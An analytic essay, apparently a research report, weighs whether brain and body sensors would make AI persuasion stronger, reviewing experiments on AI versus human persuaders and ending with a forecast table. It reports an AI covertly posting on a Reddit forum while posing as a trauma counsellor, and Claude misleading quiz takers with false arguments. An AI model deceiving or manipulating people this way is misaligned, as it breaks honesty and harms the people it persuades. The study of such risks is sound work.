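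These errors matter in different situations, so they don't cancel out. Advertisers can already test messages live, so the record, if anything, overstates what brain data would add to advertising. For an assistant that someone wears all day, the record is weak evidence either way.

### Weak sensors don't mean weak persuasion

Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only what sensors add, so it doesn't rule out that a more capable persuader could move people much more than skilled humans do.

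A low ceiling on persuasion would explain neuromarketing's disappointing results, but so would noisy instruments and good questionnaires. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the ceiling is low, and thinks results like these would be 90% likely if it is and 80% likely if it isn't. The results should raise their confidence only to 53%.

There is also direct evidence that an AI can persuade strongly without sensors. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with elite debaters and canvassers, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI that had only text, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

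The humans did not seem to fall short because they read people poorly. The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic questions in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

An AI could also persuade people by finding things that really are good for them. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. Johnson gained influence by getting senators the seats they wanted, although many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could arrange far more deals. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and that this bound is probably superhuman for a sufficiently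 intelligent AI.

This argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it, and it leaves out that Johnson's office put him in the middle of every trade. An AI would need a similar position. To find the deals, it would also need to know what people want, but they will often tell it. A pulse reading would help mainly with haggling over who gets how much.

An AI might also gain more influence through long relationships. The debaters, the canvassers and the AI were all strangers to the people they talked to, and most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within ten months. Even if a second conversation only restored the original effect, an AI that people talked to every week could keep their opinions shifted for as long as the conversations continued. Nobody has tested this, and familiarity may also make a persuader less effective. In the quiz experiment, people trusted Claude less after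 catching it in a false argument.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and said this could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News).

Three years later, the forecast looks right for typed conversations with strangers, where AI has beaten some of the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. It is much less clear whether the forecast holds for persuasion in general. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, starting movements, capturing attention and lying. On that definition, Linch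 places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

Linch still expects AI to surpass the best humans at persuasion. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) describes this as an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not as a kind of hypnosis. But given recent evidence of how fast AI is speeding up its own development, Linch now thinks such an AI is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. If it arrives later, the order Altman predicted may not hold for persuasion in this broader sense.

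Linch argues that ethical experiments underestimate what AI can do. When OpenAI had paid raters compare GPT-4o's arguments with those of people on a Reddit forum for changing minds, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich secretly let it post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile of users, but it also lied about who it was, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. The raters judged quality, while the forum users reported changing their minds, so the gap doesn't show how much the lying helped, though people who misuse AI won't follow research ethics either.

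#### How well people defend themselves

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are good at working out whom to trust. He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that mass persuasion by politicians, preachers or advertisers almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. There is an evolutionary reason to expect this resistance, since people who were easily manipulated by untrustworthy strangers would have done badly. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post from the AI safety community, also accepts this reasoning.

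Mercier's view fits both neuromarketing's record and the small effects of campaign advertising well. But it is a claim about untrusted sources, and an assistant that has given someone good advice for a year is no longer untrusted. The view also doesn't rule out persuasion by evidence, since people who judge sources well should change their minds when they hear good reasons.

People may also be less guarded with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought a person wrote them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it. Few people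 care much about when to exercise, so the effect might disappear on subjects that matter more to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the human persuaders did. If AI merely caught people off guard, its effect would probably have faded unusually fast, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

Some defences seem to work against AI. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI-written advertisements to human ones by 18 percentage points overall, but had no preference when the advertisements used scarcity, as in "only three left". The paper's explanation is that shoppers have learned to recognise this trick. Another is that there may be few ways to write "only three left", which gives a better writer less room to improve on it. The study measured only preferences, not purchases.

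#### Acting against one's own interests

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that skilled humans are already close to the limit because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. They criticise tests in which people lose nothing by being persuaded, or give only a small donation of the kind people often make anyway.

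*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that events are already proving this prediction false. It cites the debates in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, and several suicides linked to chatbots. The debates don't test the prediction, because GPT-4's opponents lost nothing by agreeing with it. The suicides are a serious reason for concern, but without a comparison they cannot show what part the chatbots played, or whether a trained human would have had less influence.

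Better evidence comes from the quiz in which wrong answers cost people money. Claude misled quiz takers more often than human persuaders did, but those humans were untrained, and the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their interests. The fundraising experiment used trained canvassers, and the AI raised three times as much as they did, but the donations came out of a £1 bonus. The prediction has therefore not been refuted, though AI outperformed humans in the closest available tests.

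Some evidence suggests that skilled humans are near a limit. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than they did. Perhaps a given amount of text can move a stranger only so far. The AI got past that limit by writing more, but it has little room to go further. Its replies added up to about 1,900 words per conversation, which take about eight minutes to read at a typical speed. Twice as much text would take about 16 minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14. Further gains would have to come from longer conversations, better arguments or a better choice of arguments, and sensors could help much only with the choice.

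#### Getting people to listen

In their earlier study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on persuasion. But they thought attention might be a more important obstacle, because it is unclear whether people will sit through long political conversations with an AI unless someone pays them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience.

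The election result is weak evidence because AI-made advertisements aren't conversations, and many things besides advertising move an election by four points. Tadepalli's most useful figure comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. If the chatbot had shifted everyone who replied by three points, the average shift among all the voters it texted would have been 0.05 points. Sensors that made the chatbot 10% more persuasive would have added 0.005 points, while getting twice as many people to reply would have added 0.05.

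Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also distinguishes the ability to persuade from real-world influence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more generally that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. For persuasion, the obstacles include platforms that verify their users, campaigns that are slow to adopt new methods, and rivals. If both sides use equally good AI, much of the effect should cancel out.

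These obstacles limit how many people an AI reaches, but not how far it can move someone who is listening. They give the least protection to people who already talk to an AI every day. Binder adds that competition between AIs may not stay even, because a slightly better one could use its gains to pull further ahead. On present evidence, there is probably a limit to how far one conversation can move a stranger. It is unknown whether there is a low limit on what an AI could do over months with someone who trusts it.

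### What sensors would add in four situations

The forecasts below are judgements, not findings from any study. Each percentage is how much a persuader's effect would likely increase if it had brain or body data in addition to what it could easily learn without them. For example, a 5% increase would turn a shift of 10 points into 10.5.

The forecasts for mass messages use the selection formula, with true effects that vary by about half their average, as in the campaign advertisements. In live conversation, the AI that switched between techniques to win petition signatures gained at most 2.5 of its 23.7 points by adapting, so adapting 25% better would add less than 3% to the total.

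Adapting to the person could matter more over months. If the person's words correlate at 0.4 with their response and a separate bodily signal correlates at 0.15, the two together correlate at 0.43, which is 7% higher than the words alone. If training on that person's data raised the signal's correlation to 0.3, the improvement would be 25%. If half of the assistant's influence comes from adapting to the person, its total effect would grow by 3% to 12%.

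| Situation | Evidence | Likely added effect (judgement) | Confidence (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one message for a mass audience | Many forecasting studies, mostly small; no trial of messages chosen with brain data | 1–10% if the alternative is a survey; 0–2% if it is a large live test | Fairly high for live tests, moderate for surveys |
| Targeting one person once | Weak prediction of individual choices; personal information in text added about 5% | About 1%; 0–3% is plausible | Moderate |
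| A live conversation | One experiment with 24 people, which changed the AI's instructions as well as its data; poor detection of feelings in strangers | About 2%; 0–10% is plausible, and more if the person is silent or hiding something | Low |
| Months of contact with continuous sensing | No direct test; watches read feelings only slightly better in people they have already observed | About 5%; 0–20% is plausible, and more if sensors improve greatly | Very low |
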